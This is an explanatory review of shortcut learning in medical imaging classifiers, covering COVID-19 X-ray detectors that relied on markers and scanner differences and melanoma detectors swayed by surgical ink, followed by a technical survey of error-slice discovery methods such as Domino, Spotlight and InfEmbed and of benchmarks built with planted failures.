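Early in the pandemic, many developers of COVID-19 detectors took their positive X-rays from one collection and their negative X-rays from another. Any difference between the collections then correlated perfectly with the label, which DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) call worst-case confounding in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They rebuilt such a dataset from the NIH collection and 408 images from an online collection of COVID-19 cases, compiled from figures in scientific papers and other web sources. They built a second dataset entirely from the Valencia region of Spain, with 96,270 negative images from one hospital and 1,596 positive images from several.

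DeGrave and colleagues measured internal AUROCs above 0.99 for both datasets, but only 0.76 and 0.70 when they tested each network on the other's dataset. They say that half of the performance was lost, which is true of the margin above 0.5, the AUROC of random guessing. The Allen School (2021), the researchers' department at the University of Washington, overstated the result by announcing that accuracy fell by half.

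The researchers had expected the Spanish dataset to do better because all its images came from one region, but its positive and negative images still came from different sets of hospitals and different periods. They also tested other explanations for the fall, but the gap was the same for simpler networks and for networks scored against stricter labels, which counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on it.

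The external test showed that the networks depended on something local but did not identify it, so the researchers used three other techniques. Saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a network's output, often highlighted left-right markers, image edges and the diaphragm as well as the lungs. The researchers then trained a generative network to redraw negative X-rays as positive ones and vice versa. It changed the opacity of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added and removed markers and altered the image borders.

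Finally, they edited the X-rays themselves. Swapping the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray raised the network's output for the negative one from odds of about one in a million to roughly even. The probability for the positive one changed much less and stayed near 99%. Moving the shoulders in a negative image up to the top corners, where they usually appear in the positive images, also raised the score. Swapping random patches of the same size changed the output far less. These edits are the most direct evidence because they change one feature and leave the lungs alone, but the published figures come from a few images and don't show how often a marker determines the network's output.

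Few patients seem to have been at risk. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use of these models was probably "rare or nonexistent", although several hospitals had installed one of them, COVID-Net, for purposes that remain unclear.

### What an external score can miss

A shortcut can go undetected in an external test if the same cue exists in both datasets. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, and their AUROCs on outside images were 0.949 or higher. If COVID-19 is more common among men in both datasets, a network that gives men higher scores will do well in both without using any information from the lungs. The position of the shoulders also differed between positive and negative images in both datasets. Shortcuts may therefore account for some of the external AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.70 for COVID-19 too. The researchers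 conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance reflects signs of disease, though they didn't measure that share directly.

Shortcuts that come from ordinary medical practice are the most likely to carry over to other hospitals. Zech and colleagues point out that hospitals everywhere use portable scanners for patients too ill to go to the radiology department, so a network could learn that portable images more often show pneumonia, and this would hold at every hospital. Chest drains are a similar cue. The networks in the previous section, which were trained on Stanford's X-rays, still had a drain gap on NIH images.

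The external score can also fall for reasons other than a shortcut. Mount Sinai's labels counted pneumonia as present if a radiologist's report mentioned it as a possibility, which is a looser standard than the NIH's. Most of Mount Sinai's images came from inpatients on portable scanners, while all of Indiana's came from outpatients. Zech and colleagues add that an external score may be higher than the internal one, for example if a doctor has picked clear cases for the outside test. An external AUROC is also an average, so a model that does equally well at two hospitals may be failing on the same small group of patients at both.

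### Contrast and sharpness

A careful developer can see and remove markers and scanner labels. Differences in contrast and sharpness, however, depend on the machine and its software and affect the whole image, including the lungs. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) studied these differences in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*. They wanted to check a dataset before anyone trained a diagnostic model on it.

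Researchers randomly split 46,894 normal chest X-rays from a Boston hospital into two halves and altered the contrast of one half. They then trained a network, which they called a contrast detective, to tell the halves apart. Since no image showed disease, the network could learn only contrast. They trained a sharpness detective in the same way. They tested both on COVID-19 X-rays from Henry Ford Health in Michigan, where positive and negative patients came from the same hospitals in the same months. To pass, the detectives had to be unable to separate positive from negative patients on the original images, but able to do so after the researchers altered the contrast or sharpness of the positive images. Their AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.56 on the original images and 1.00 after the alteration.

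On COVIDx, a popular public dataset pooled from many sources, the sharpness detective separated positive from negative patients with an AUROC of 0.84, and the contrast detective did so with an AUROC of 0.81. On three datasets that medical institutions collected, both detectives had AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.56. Zhang and colleagues describe these three datasets as free of the two shortcuts, but they also treat any AUROC significantly different from 0.5 as evidence of a shortcut, and by that rule all three have at least a slight one.

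They then trained one diagnostic network on COVIDx and another on the Henry Ford images:

| Training data | Internal test | University of Wisconsin | Valencia | US multi-centre collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

A developer comparing only internal scores would have chosen the COVIDx network, which was nearly useless elsewhere. The table does not prove that contrast and sharpness caused the failure, since a pooled dataset also has different markers, positions and patients. Testing this would require equalising contrast and sharpness in COVIDx, retraining the network and measuring how much of the external performance loss disappeared. Zhang and colleagues leave such repairs to future work.

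The Valencia column also helps explain the Spanish result from 2020. Zhang and colleagues took both positive and negative images from the region's COVID-19 collection, and the detectives found almost nothing. DeGrave and colleagues had paired positive images from that region with negative images from a different collection, and their network learned shortcuts. The source of the negative images therefore matters a great deal.

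### Ink around moles

In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), Winkler, Fink and colleagues tested whether the violet surgical ink that dermatologists use to mark moles affected a melanoma detector already approved as a medical device in Europe. They used three sets of images with 130 moles or melanomas in each. According to Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis* (2019), the ink raised the detector's melanoma scores and significantly lowered its specificity, so the detector mistook more harmless moles for melanomas.

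The sets are small, but this is the only one of the five studies that tested a product on the market. A marked mole is usually one a doctor already finds suspicious, so the ink, like the chest drain, reflects a human judgement that the model then appears to confirm. Like the tokens on X-rays, ink is easy to avoid once people know about it, and Healio's headline advice is to keep marked skin out of the images.

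### Newer and larger models

Most of the networks in these studies are small by current standards. Three of the five groups used DenseNet-121, which dates from 2017 and has about 8 million weights. Zhang and colleagues trained networks of five designs dating from 2014 to 2022, the largest with 138 million weights, and all five learned the contrast and sharpness cues perfectly. A newer design therefore does not stop a network from learning such a cue when the cue predicts the label in the training data.

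A large model pretrained on images from many hospitals may still encode the site. Badgeley and colleagues took embeddings from a network trained only on everyday photographs, and the X-rays still separated by scanner more than by anything else. If a network can pick up scanner differences without any medical training, adding more hospitals to the training data may not remove those differences from the embeddings. The MedCLIP results described earlier provide limited evidence on this question because they concern drains, not hospitals.

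Cheplygina (2024) reports a more recent experiment with ordinary convolutional networks, which most of the studies above also used. Every network trained on PadChest, the Spanish hospital dataset that DeGrave and colleagues used, scored above chance even when the clinically relevant part of each chest X-ray was hidden. The rest of the image therefore contains information correlated with the diagnosis. Some of it may reflect the hospital or scanner, but some may be medically legitimate, such as the patient's build or a visibly enlarged heart.

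Researchers still train on the kind of pooled data that caused the trouble in 2020. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* (Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues, August 2026) used a public COVID-19 collection from many hospitals and countries. The paper cites DeGrave and colleagues, and its training method penalises a network for attending to anything outside the lungs. The method raised a DenseNet-121's F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, from 0.899 to 0.931. But Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which shortcuts remained in images cut down to the lungs, and suggest that contrast and sharpness may be the reason. A test on images from the same pool also can't show whether a network has stopped recognising the sources. Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues also added flipped, rotated and blurred copies of the rarer images before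 dividing the data, and describe no step to keep copies of one X-ray on the same side of the split, so some test images may be near-duplicates of training images.

None of these results directly measures whether a large pretrained medical model encodes the site an image came from. Repeating Zech and colleagues' test, which predicts the hospital, on such a model's embeddings could measure this.

### Why clustering errors did not find these cues

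Two of the five groups looked at how images were arranged in an embedding, but none found its cue by clustering a model's errors. Zech and colleagues found that the hospital accounted for more of the variation between images than pneumonia did, and Badgeley and colleagues found a similar result for scanners. Both plotted all the images, not just the ones the model got wrong, and used the plots to support conclusions that rest on other tests.

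| Study | Main evidence for the cue | How the researchers identified it |
|---|---|---|
| Zech and colleagues | External tests and cohorts with altered pneumonia rates | A network that names the hospital, then looking at images |
| Badgeley and colleagues | Test sets matched on patient traits and care | Hospital records of the scanner and the order |
| DeGrave and colleagues | External tests | Saliency maps, a generative network and edited images |
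| Winkler and colleagues | Images of moles with surgical ink | Knowledge of how dermatologists work |
| Zhang and colleagues | Detectives trained on altered normal X-rays | Knowledge of how X-ray machines differ |

Most of the findings therefore came from outside data, controlled resampling and knowledge of hospital practice. To trace the drop in the external score to the markers and shoulders, DeGrave and colleagues also needed tools that explain a network's output.

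Clustering the network's errors would have revealed little in the COVID-19 case. The network had an internal AUROC above 0.99, so it made few mistakes on its internal test set. A slice discovery method can only return groups of images it has received, and that set did not include the patients the network would fail, such as people with COVID-19 whose X-rays carry the NIH's marker, because every NIH image was negative.

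The pooled pneumonia data suit clustering better because they include some NIH patients with pneumonia, whom the network trained on both hospitals probably scored too low. Because the hospital dominates the embedding, clustering might well separate these patients from the rest. But the records also list the hospital, so a developer could check it directly. Clustering would have been more useful for the emergency department's X-rays at Mount Sinai. The researchers knew which X-rays came from that department but did not know that their colours were reversed, and a cluster of reversed images would have been hard to overlook.

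## How the discovery algorithms work

If the records list the hospital, a developer can compare the model's performance across hospitals. Programs can automate this check for every recorded attribute and for combinations of attributes. Embedding methods have to form the groups themselves, and they differ mainly in how they form them and how they direct the search towards errors.

### Searching the recorded attributes

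Slice Finder (2019) and SliceLine (2021) search tables in which each row is an example and each column an attribute. Eyuboglu and colleagues describe the slices in this kind of search as conditions on the data, such as "nationality = Peruvian". A slice can combine several conditions, such as "female, over 70, portable scanner".

With 20 yes-or-no attributes, there are 40 groups with one condition, 760 with two and 9,120 with three. A program doesn't have to test them all, because adding a condition never makes a group larger. If a developer wants only groups of at least 30 patients, and only 15 patients over 70 had a portable scan, the program can skip every narrower group within those 15.

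Statistical significance alone is a poor way to choose among the remaining groups. Suppose a model is wrong on 6% of 100,000 images in a group and on 5% of 100,000 others. The gap is nearly ten standard errors wide, so it is almost certainly real, but few developers would act on one percentage point. The effect size, which is the gap divided by the typical spread of the errors within the two groups, is about 0.04 here. It is about 1.2 for the invented hospital in the first section, where the model missed 50% of untreated patients and 5% of treated ones.

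Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If a model did equally well on all 9,920 groups, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 500 of them. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of about 0.0005% per group that small error slices will often fail to meet. A less strict correction limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups. Embedding methods have the same problem, because a program that makes many clusters and ranks them by error will put some near the top by chance.

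### Clustering one class at a time

GEORGE, a method by Sohoni and colleagues, first finds groups and then retrains the model on them. To find the groups, the researchers train an ordinary classifier, compress its embeddings with UMAP, and cluster each class separately, so every image in a cluster has the same label.

They first tried k-means and Gaussian mixtures, which model the data as overlapping bell-shaped clouds, and saw by eye that both often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones. K-means can miss them because it is designed to minimise the total squared distance between the points and their centres. If 1,000 ordinary images have a standard deviation of 1 along one direction and ten unusual images lie five units away, giving the ten their own centre reduces the total by about 250, but splitting the 1,000 in half reduces it by about 640. With two clusters, k-means therefore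 splits the ordinary images and groups the unusual ones with one of the halves.

GEORGE separates small groups by over-clustering, which means making more clusters than the data seem to need, and then filters out the spurious ones. It chooses the number of clusters with the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. Sohoni and colleagues admit that this score has flaws and that it wrongly indicated that one set of external embeddings was unsuitable for clustering.

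GEORGE can also restrict clustering to the part of the embedding perpendicular to the model's decision boundary. As discussed in the first section, groups with different error rates have to differ in that direction. Without this restriction, the clustering ignores errors, and many clusters may be groups that the model handles well.

PlaneSpot, the method of Plumb and colleagues, also works on one class at a time but includes the model's confidence in the clustering. It compresses each embedding to two numbers with scvis, a tool biologists use to identify cell types, which can also be small groups in high-dimensional data. It rescales both numbers to between 0 and 1 and adds a third coordinate, the model's confidence in the correct class multiplied by a weight w. It then clusters these triples with a Gaussian mixture, choosing the number of clusters by a standard criterion that rewards a close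 fit and penalises extra clusters.

Adding confidence would do little if the embedding were long. Suppose an embedding has 128 independent coordinates, each with a variance of 1. The average squared distance between two images is then 256, and a confidence between 0 and 1 can add at most 1. On PlaneSpot's map, the squared distance is at most 2, and with w = 1 the confidence can add up to 1. Eyuboglu and colleagues tried appending the loss, which is large when the model gives the correct answer a low probability, to a long embedding. Clustering often missed the failing slices, probably because the other dimensions outweighed the loss.

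### Searching directly for errors

d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, do not divide the data into clusters. They look for one region of the embedding space where the average loss is as high as possible. The region has a centre, and each image has a weight that falls with its distance from the centre:

weight = max(1 − τ × distance², 0)

The number τ sets how narrow the region is. If τ is 0.25, an image at distance 1 has a weight of 0.75, and images at distance 2 or more have a weight of 0. The program adjusts the centre and τ to maximise the weighted average loss, subject to a minimum total weight. Without this minimum, the region could shrink to the single image with the highest loss. The search starts with a region that covers the whole dataset and gradually lowers the required weight until it is just above the minimum.

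To find another spotlight, the program reduces the loss of images that already had a high weight, setting it to zero for the image with the highest weight, and searches again. The researchers tried minimum spotlight sizes from 0.1% to 10% of the data. They chose 2% for images because small spotlights contained too few images to show a pattern and large ones were too broad.

A spotlight can cover several classes, but a GEORGE cluster cannot. On ImageNet's validation set, one spotlight contained many kinds of tools, and another contained green plants, often with an animal hiding among them. GEORGE's clustering failed on the same data because each class had only 50 images to cluster.

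A false positive and a false negative can have the same loss. If a model gives a healthy patient a 90% chance of disease and a sick patient a 10% chance, both predictions have a loss of −ln(0.1), or about 2.3. Eyuboglu and colleagues point out that a spotlight can therefore mix the two kinds of error, which may have different causes.

Barlow, a tool that Singla and colleagues introduced in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (2020), describes a failing group with a rule. It represents each image by the features of a robust network, which is trained to resist tiny pixel changes designed to fool it. It then fits a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about feature values, to separate the images that the tested model got wrong from those it got right. In the published examples, the tree has only one question, so a single feature defines the failing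 group. To show what this feature is, Barlow displays the images that activate it most strongly and marks the responsible areas.

In the invented hospital data, a feature that responds to chest drains might give the rule "drain feature below 0.5". This rule would select the 200 untreated patients, who have an error rate of 50% against 14% overall and account for 71% of all errors. Barlow reports the same two figures, error rate and coverage, for each group it selects. But it can only describe failures that the robust network has a feature for. The analysis used ImageNet's training images because that set is larger and the model still made more mistakes on it.

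In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022), Jain and colleagues fit a support vector machine for each class in CLIP's embedding space. This standard algorithm places a straight boundary between the images the model gets right and those it gets wrong, with as wide a margin as possible. The direction perpendicular to the boundary runs from images the model tends to get right to images it tends to get wrong, and an image's position along it shows how typical the image is of the failure. The method can also use CLIP's sentence embeddings to find captions that match the direction. Because it gives only one direction per class, it can't represent two unrelated failures in the same class separately.

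### Domino's mixture model

Domino, which Eyuboglu and colleagues based partly on Spotlight, clusters embeddings while taking the type of error into account. It covers the whole dataset with slices and keeps those where the model performs poorly. It also tries to describe each slice in words.

After embedding the images and compressing the embeddings, Domino fits a mixture model, which assumes that each image belongs to one of a fixed number of slices, some more common than others. Within a slice, the embeddings follow a bell curve with its own mean and spread in each dimension. Each slice also has its own proportions of true labels and of predictions. For example, 90% of the patients in one slice might be sick, while the classifier calls most of them healthy. Within a slice, the mixture model treats the embedding, label and prediction as independent.

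The program chooses the slices' parameters to make the observed data as likely as possible. The quantity it maximises is

sum over images of log [ sum over slices of P(slice) × P(embedding | slice) × P(label | slice)^γ × P(prediction | slice)^γ ]

The weight γ (gamma) controls how much the label and the prediction count relative to the embedding. At γ = 0 they have no effect, and Domino becomes an ordinary Gaussian mixture that groups similar images.

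A small example shows the effect. Suppose embeddings have one dimension and there are two equally large slices, A and B, with the same mix of true labels. Slice A has a mean of 0, slice B has a mean of 2, and both have a variance of 1. The model predicts "positive" for 90% of the images in A and 20% of those in B. Consider an image at 1.2 that the model called positive. The height of A's bell curve at 1.2 is proportional to e^(−0.72), or 0.487, and the height of B's to e^(−0.32), or 0.726. The probability that the image belongs to A is then

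γ = 0: 0.487 / (0.487 + 0.726) = 0.40

γ = 1: (0.9 × 0.487) / (0.9 × 0.487 + 0.2 × 0.726) = 0.75

Its position favours B, but its prediction moves it to A.

Eyuboglu and colleagues set γ to 10. In the example, this would make the odds in favour of A about 2.3 million to one, and a positive image would have to lie beyond 8.5 before B became the more likely slice. But a real embedding with 128 dimensions contributes 128 factors to the product, while the label and the prediction contribute one each. Setting γ to 10 in effect counts each of those two factors ten times, so it is a more moderate choice than the example suggests.

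With a large γ, Domino is more likely to return slices on which the model does badly, but the images within each slice may have less in common. In the extreme, the slices would just separate true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. A small γ gives groups of similar images, but the model may do well on them. Eyuboglu and colleagues advise users to lower γ when slices seem incoherent and raise it when the model does well on them. Users must judge coherence by eye, so they may keep adjusting γ until they see a pattern they like.

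#### Fitting the model

Domino uses expectation-maximisation to estimate which slice each image belongs to and the properties of each slice, alternating between the two. The expectation step uses the current slices to calculate the probability that each image belongs to each slice, as in the example above. The maximisation step recalculates every slice's size, mean, spread, label proportions and prediction proportions from the images, weighting each image by its probability of belonging to that slice. At γ = 1, the image at 1.2 counts as three quarters of an image in A and one quarter in B. Domino repeats the two steps until the values settle.

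This procedure can give different slices depending on where it starts. When it started from k-means clusters of the embeddings, the slices mixed correct and incorrect predictions. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore start each slice with images that almost all share the same true label and prediction. With two classes there are four combinations of label and prediction, so each combination starts with at least six of Domino's 25 slices.

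Domino returns the slices in which the proportions of labels and of predictions differ most. If 80% of the images in a slice are truly positive but the model calls only 20% positive, the slice's score is the sum of the differences for the two classes, 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. A slice with equal numbers of false positives and false negatives would score zero, even if every prediction in it were wrong, because its proportions of labels and predictions would be identical. Domino makes such slices less likely by starting each slice with one type of error and giving labels and predictions a high weight.

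#### Naming a slice

Domino needs a list of candidate phrases to name a slice. For celebrity portraits, Eyuboglu and colleagues wrote 30 templates, such as "a photo of a [blank] woman". A language model filled in the blanks to produce 100,000 phrases, and they kept the 10,000 it rated most plausible. For ImageNet they used the 10,000 most common words on English Wikipedia, and for chest X-rays they used 159,830 phrases from physicians' reports.

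Domino averages the embeddings of the images in the slice and subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class. It then takes the dot product of this difference with each candidate phrase's embedding and returns the phrase with the highest value.

Without the subtraction, the best match would often be the name of the class. In a simplified example, embeddings have two coordinates, "car" and "interior". The slice's average is (0.9, 0.4), and the average of all cars is (0.9, 0.1). The phrase "car" lies at (1, 0) and "dashboard" at (0.6, 0.8). Before the subtraction, "car" scores 0.90 and "dashboard" 0.86. Subtracting the class average from the slice's average leaves (0, 0.3), so "car" scores 0 and "dashboard" 0.24.

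The phrase therefore describes how the slice differs from the rest of its class, which may not be why the model fails on it. The phrase also has to be on the list, and one for collapsed lungs without a drain might not be, since radiologists have little reason to note that a drain is absent.

### Grouping errors by the training images behind them

Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings*, object that γ is hard to tune and that image-text embeddings may not exist for a new kind of data. Their method, InfEmbed, instead considers a slice coherent if the same training examples led to the model's errors on its members.

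To measure this, they use influence functions, which estimate how the loss on a test example would change if developers removed one training example and retrained the model:

influence = (gradient for the training example) × H⁻¹ × (gradient for the test example)

A gradient lists how much the loss on an example would change if each of the model's weights rose slightly. Training on an example helps with the test example if an adjustment that reduces the training example's loss also reduces the test example's loss. The matrix H describes how the loss on the training data curves as the weights change, and its inverse corrects for how far the weights would actually move.

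A network is too large for an exact calculation. One experiment used only 8.9 million weights from a small network, and H would still have had about 79 trillion entries. InfEmbed instead approximates the inverse of H using 100 directions, which gives each example an influence embedding of 100 numbers. The dot product of a training example's embedding and a test example's embedding is the estimated influence of one on the other. The training data therefore affected test examples with similar embeddings in similar ways, and InfEmbed groups these examples with k-means.

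If the calculation uses only the network's last layer, the similarity between two test examples before the correction by H is simply

(label − prediction) · (label′ − prediction′) × (embedding · embedding′)

where each dot multiplies two lists coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products. Suppose the model gives two patients with a collapsed lung a 10% and a 20% chance of having one. Their differences between label and prediction are (0.9, −0.9) and (0.8, −0.8), and the first factor is 1.44. If the model gave the second patient a 95% chance, the factor would be only 0.09. If the second patient were healthy and the model gave a 90% chance of a collapsed lung, it would be −1.62. The formula therefore groups errors of the same type on similar images, as Domino does, but without a γ. The user does still have to choose the number of clusters, the layers and the number of directions.

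With InfEmbed-Rule, the user sets a maximum accuracy and a minimum size for each cluster, such as 40% and 25 images, instead of choosing the number of clusters. The algorithm splits the data into a few clusters, then keeps splitting each one until it meets both criteria or becomes too small.

Because InfEmbed links test errors to training data, it can also list the training examples that most harmed the model's predictions on a slice, which Wang and colleagues call the slice's opponents. On ImageNet, one slice included both vine snakes and analogue clocks. All the opponents they examined contained a clock hand, which resembles a thin snake. A method that only grouped similar photographs would probably not have put these two classes together. Errors with a common cause therefore need not share a feature that a person would readily name. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the user still has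 to work out which feature of the opponents caused the errors.

### The model's own embedding or an external one

The choice of embedding affects what a method can find and who can use it.

| Method | Source of the embedding | What the user needs from the tested model |
|---|---|---|
| GEORGE | The model itself | Its internal activations |
| PlaneSpot | The model itself | Activations and confidence |
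| Spotlight | The model itself | Activations and losses |
| InfEmbed | The model's gradients | Weights and training data |
| Barlow | A robust network | Predictions |
| Jain and colleagues | CLIP | Predictions |
| Domino | CLIP or a medical equivalent | Predictions |

A hospital that buys a classifier may have access only to its predictions, in which case it could use only the last three methods.

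A model's own embedding contains the features the model uses, so if the model relies on chest drains, its embedding probably registers them. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that using a model's own embedding was much less of a disadvantage when a spurious cue caused the failure than when the slice was rare or mislabelled. If a model has never learned to recognise a rare subgroup, its embedding may contain nothing that distinguishes that subgroup.

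Jain and colleagues also had trouble when they fitted their boundary in the tested model's own embedding space. The model classifies an image by a weighted sum of its embedding values, so with two classes it is right about a positive image exactly when this sum exceeds a threshold. Its final layer is therefore already a straight boundary between right and wrong answers, and fitting a new boundary mostly recovers it. The result closely matched the model's confidence, which is available without fitting a boundary. The model had also fitted its training data perfectly, and their boundary classed every training image as correct, including those from the subgroup on which the model failed. An embedding from another network, trained only to recognise ImageNet's categories, worked nearly as well as CLIP's, which suggests that independence from the tested model's training data matters more here than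 the link to language.

However, an external embedding has to suit the images. Eyuboglu and colleagues expected CLIP to represent X-rays poorly, so they trained image-text networks on chest X-rays and the radiologists' reports, one of them on 89,651 pairs. Few hospitals could do this for every type of image. The researchers also warn that CLIP may carry biases from the web data it was trained on, which could make some groups harder to discover.

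### Newer designs

#### Measuring coherence directly

Most of these methods rely on clustering to produce coherent slices, but they don't measure coherence. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou et al., 2025) introduces MCSD, which replaces clustering with a search that maximises both loss and a measure of coherence.

One algorithm links each image to its nearest neighbours in CLIP's embedding space. A slice's manifold compactness is the average number of its members' nearest neighbours that are also in the slice. If each image has ten neighbours and on average eight of them belong to the slice, its compactness is 8. A slice of any shape can be compact as long as neighbours stay together, whereas variance penalises shapes such as a long curved band. In a collection of celebrity portraits, narrowing a group by hair colour or sex always raised its compactness but did not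 always lower its variance.

MCSD gives every image a weight w between 0 and 1 and maximises

sum of (w × loss) + λ × sum over linked pairs of (w × w′)

MCSD limits the total weight to a fixed share of the dataset. It needs this maximum because it maximises a sum, which adding an image never lowers. Spotlight needs a minimum size because it maximises an average, which is easiest to raise with few images. MCSD returns one slice per run, and the user can remove that slice and run MCSD again to find another.

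MCSD needs only the loss on each image, not class probabilities, so it also works for tasks such as object detection. But choosing a trade-off is still difficult, because λ balances errors against coherence much as γ does in Domino. Compactness also depends on the embedding, and images that are close together in CLIP's space may have nothing medically relevant in common.

#### Explanations from inside the model

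Domino names slices using CLIP, which has no connection to how the tested model reached its answers. CB-SLICE, by Konforti and colleagues, avoids this by using a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that first predicts human-readable concepts such as "asymmetry" or "dark skin" and then calculates its answer from these alone. When the answer is wrong, the cause is usually in the concepts.

CB-SLICE takes the validation images that the model got wrong. For each concept, it sets the predicted value to "absent" and then to "present" and measures how much the model's answer changes. It keeps the concepts with the largest effect in each class and clusters the images by the model's scores for these concepts. Two extra clustering terms reward slices whose members share the same true concepts and the same predicted concepts. They correspond to Domino's label and prediction terms, and a weight again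 balances them against similarity.

To explain a slice, the program changes the concepts one at a time and finds those that most affect whether an image belongs to the slice. It also ranks the slices for review, putting first those whose images share the same wrong answer and lie close together. Very small slices rank lower.

The explanation thus comes from the values that the model used. However, developers have to build the classifier with a bottleneck, and the method can describe failures only in terms of the concepts on the list. For example, CB-SLICE cannot report "surgical ink" if no one included it. It also clusters only mistakes, so developers have to check separately how often the model is right on similar images.

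#### Proposing descriptions first

The methods described so far find a group and then describe it. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues at Apple, 2025) starts with a description and then finds the group that matches it. It is designed for models that locate objects in a picture or trace their outlines. Such a model may find one bicycle in a photograph and miss another, so the method examines individual objects and regions instead of whole images. The researchers argue that clusters and lists of tags are poor at expressing relationships such as one object partly hiding another.

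Candidate descriptions come from two sources. First, given a short description of the task, a language model suggests likely difficulties, such as "bicycle lying on the ground" or "bicycle at night". Second, a vision-language model captions parts of a sample of the images, and the language model turns recurring details into more candidates.

The vision-language model then answers "yes" or "no" to whether each hypothesis's description fits each object. The program converts that model's preference for "yes" over "no" into a score between 0 and 1. If the hypothesis describes a real weakness, the tested model should make more errors as the score rises. The program discards scores of 0.5 or below, sorts the rest, moves a window along them and fits a line to the errors in each window. It keeps the hypothesis if the steepest line has a slope above 0.2.

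This resembles the search over metadata, except that a language model proposes the attributes and a vision-language model labels each image with them. Every slice has a description from the start, so nobody has to guess what a cluster of images has in common. But the method can only find failures involving attributes that the language model proposes or the captions mention, and that the vision-language model can recognise. These limits are a bigger problem for a faint line on an X-ray than for a bicycle.

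Returning to named hypotheses also brings back the problem of false alarms. The steepest of many lines can be steep by chance, especially in small windows, which may contain as few as five objects. Zhang and colleagues also describe a version that uses rank correlation and requires a p-value below 0.05, but testing 200 hypotheses once each would still produce about ten significant results even if none described a real weakness. This version also requires a correlation of at least 0.5, which filters out weak associations in large samples, but correlations of that size often arise by chance in small ones.

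## Benchmarks with planted failures

Researchers cannot count the error slices a method missed in an ordinary model because they do not have a full list of them. They therefore build models whose failures they know in advance. Eyuboglu and colleagues did this on a large scale to compare Domino with earlier methods. Plumb and colleagues tested PlaneSpot on SpotCheck, a benchmark they built from computer-drawn images.

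### How to plant a slice

Eyuboglu and colleagues begin with a collection whose labels are more detailed than the classifier needs, such as celebrity portraits with 40 recorded attributes. They pick one attribute for the classifier to predict and another to define the slice. They then alter the training data in one of three ways:

- For a rare slice, they thin out one kind of image until it makes up between 1% and 10% of its class.
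- For a correlation slice, they select images so that the label and a cue go together, with a correlation between 0.2 and 0.8. If half of the images are positive and half contain the cue, this means that 60% to 90% of the positive images contain it. The error slice consists of positive images without the cue and negative images with it.
- For a noisy-label slice, they give the wrong label to between 1% and 30% of one kind of image.

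The researchers trained a new ResNet-18, a small image network, on each altered set of images and kept the result only if accuracy on the slice was at least 10 points lower than elsewhere. This left 1,235 settings, each with a dataset, a trained model and a list of the images in the slice. The X-rays come from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital. The EEG data are 12-second recordings of brain activity for detecting seizures, and the researchers trained a different network on them.

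| Data | Rare | Correlation | Noisy labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 177 | 520 | 287 | 984 |
| Chest X-rays | 15 | 176 | 30 | 221 |
| EEG | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 202 | 706 | 327 | 1,235 |

A network trained this way may also fail on groups that nobody planted, and a method that returns one of those gets no credit. The benchmark therefore has a second version that replaces the networks with simulated models. A program draws each prediction at random, with sensitivity and specificity of 40% inside the slice and 75% outside it (80% for medical data). Errors outside the slice then follow no pattern, so the planted slice is very probably the only one to find.

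### How to score a method

Eyuboglu and colleagues run each method on one set of images and use the groups it finds to sort a separate test set. For each group, they take the ten test images that belong to it most strongly and count how many are in the planted slice. The method's precision-at-10 is the highest fraction among its groups.

This score is lenient in two ways. First, taking the best of several groups raises it even for a useless method. If a slice contains 10% of the test images and a method returns five random groups, each group's top ten would contain one slice member on average, but the best of the five would contain about two. Second, the score ignores everything after the tenth image, so a method can get a perfect score by finding only ten members of a slice of 500.

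Plumb and colleagues use a stricter score that also measures how much of the slice a method recovers. A returned group belongs to a planted slice if at least 80% of the group's images are in that slice. A method finds a slice if the groups that belong to that slice together contain at least 80% of its images. The discovery rate is the share of planted slices found, and the false discovery rate is the share of returned groups that belong to no planted slice.

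For example, a planted slice has 100 images and a method returns three groups without overlap:

- group A has 50 images, 45 of them in the slice (90%)
- group B has 30 images, 15 of them in the slice (50%)
- group C has 45 images, 38 of them in the slice (84%)

Groups A and C belong to the slice and together contain 83 of its images, so the method has found it. Group B does not, so the false discovery rate is one in three. Combining groups makes sense because a person who saw "zebras with people" and "zebras without people" could work out that the model fails on zebras.

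The false discovery rate makes sense only if the researchers know every slice on which the model fails. It also leaves out any model in which the method found nothing, so methods that often fail completely look better than they are.

### Domino's results

Domino found the planted slice in 36% of the 1,235 settings, 12 percentage points more than the best earlier method. Eyuboglu and colleagues count a slice as found when the precision exceeds a threshold, but they do not state the one used for this figure, so their average scores are easier to interpret.

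The Domino paper tested its mixture model separately by giving every method the same embeddings that Domino uses. On rare and noisy-label slices in photographs, the mixture model had a precision-at-10 of 0.639, about twice that of GEORGE, the next best method. But on correlation slices in photographs, it did worse than a much simpler baseline that splits the images into true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. This baseline also did well on correlation slices in the X-ray and EEG data.

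The invented hospital from the first section shows how a method without an embedding can do so well. The model there misses 140 collapsed lungs, 100 of them in untreated patients. Ten misses picked at random would include about seven untreated patients, a precision-at-10 of about 0.7. When a model relies strongly on a cue, most of its false negatives are positive cases without the cue. Eyuboglu and colleagues conclude that looking at the confusion matrix may be enough when the correlation is strong.

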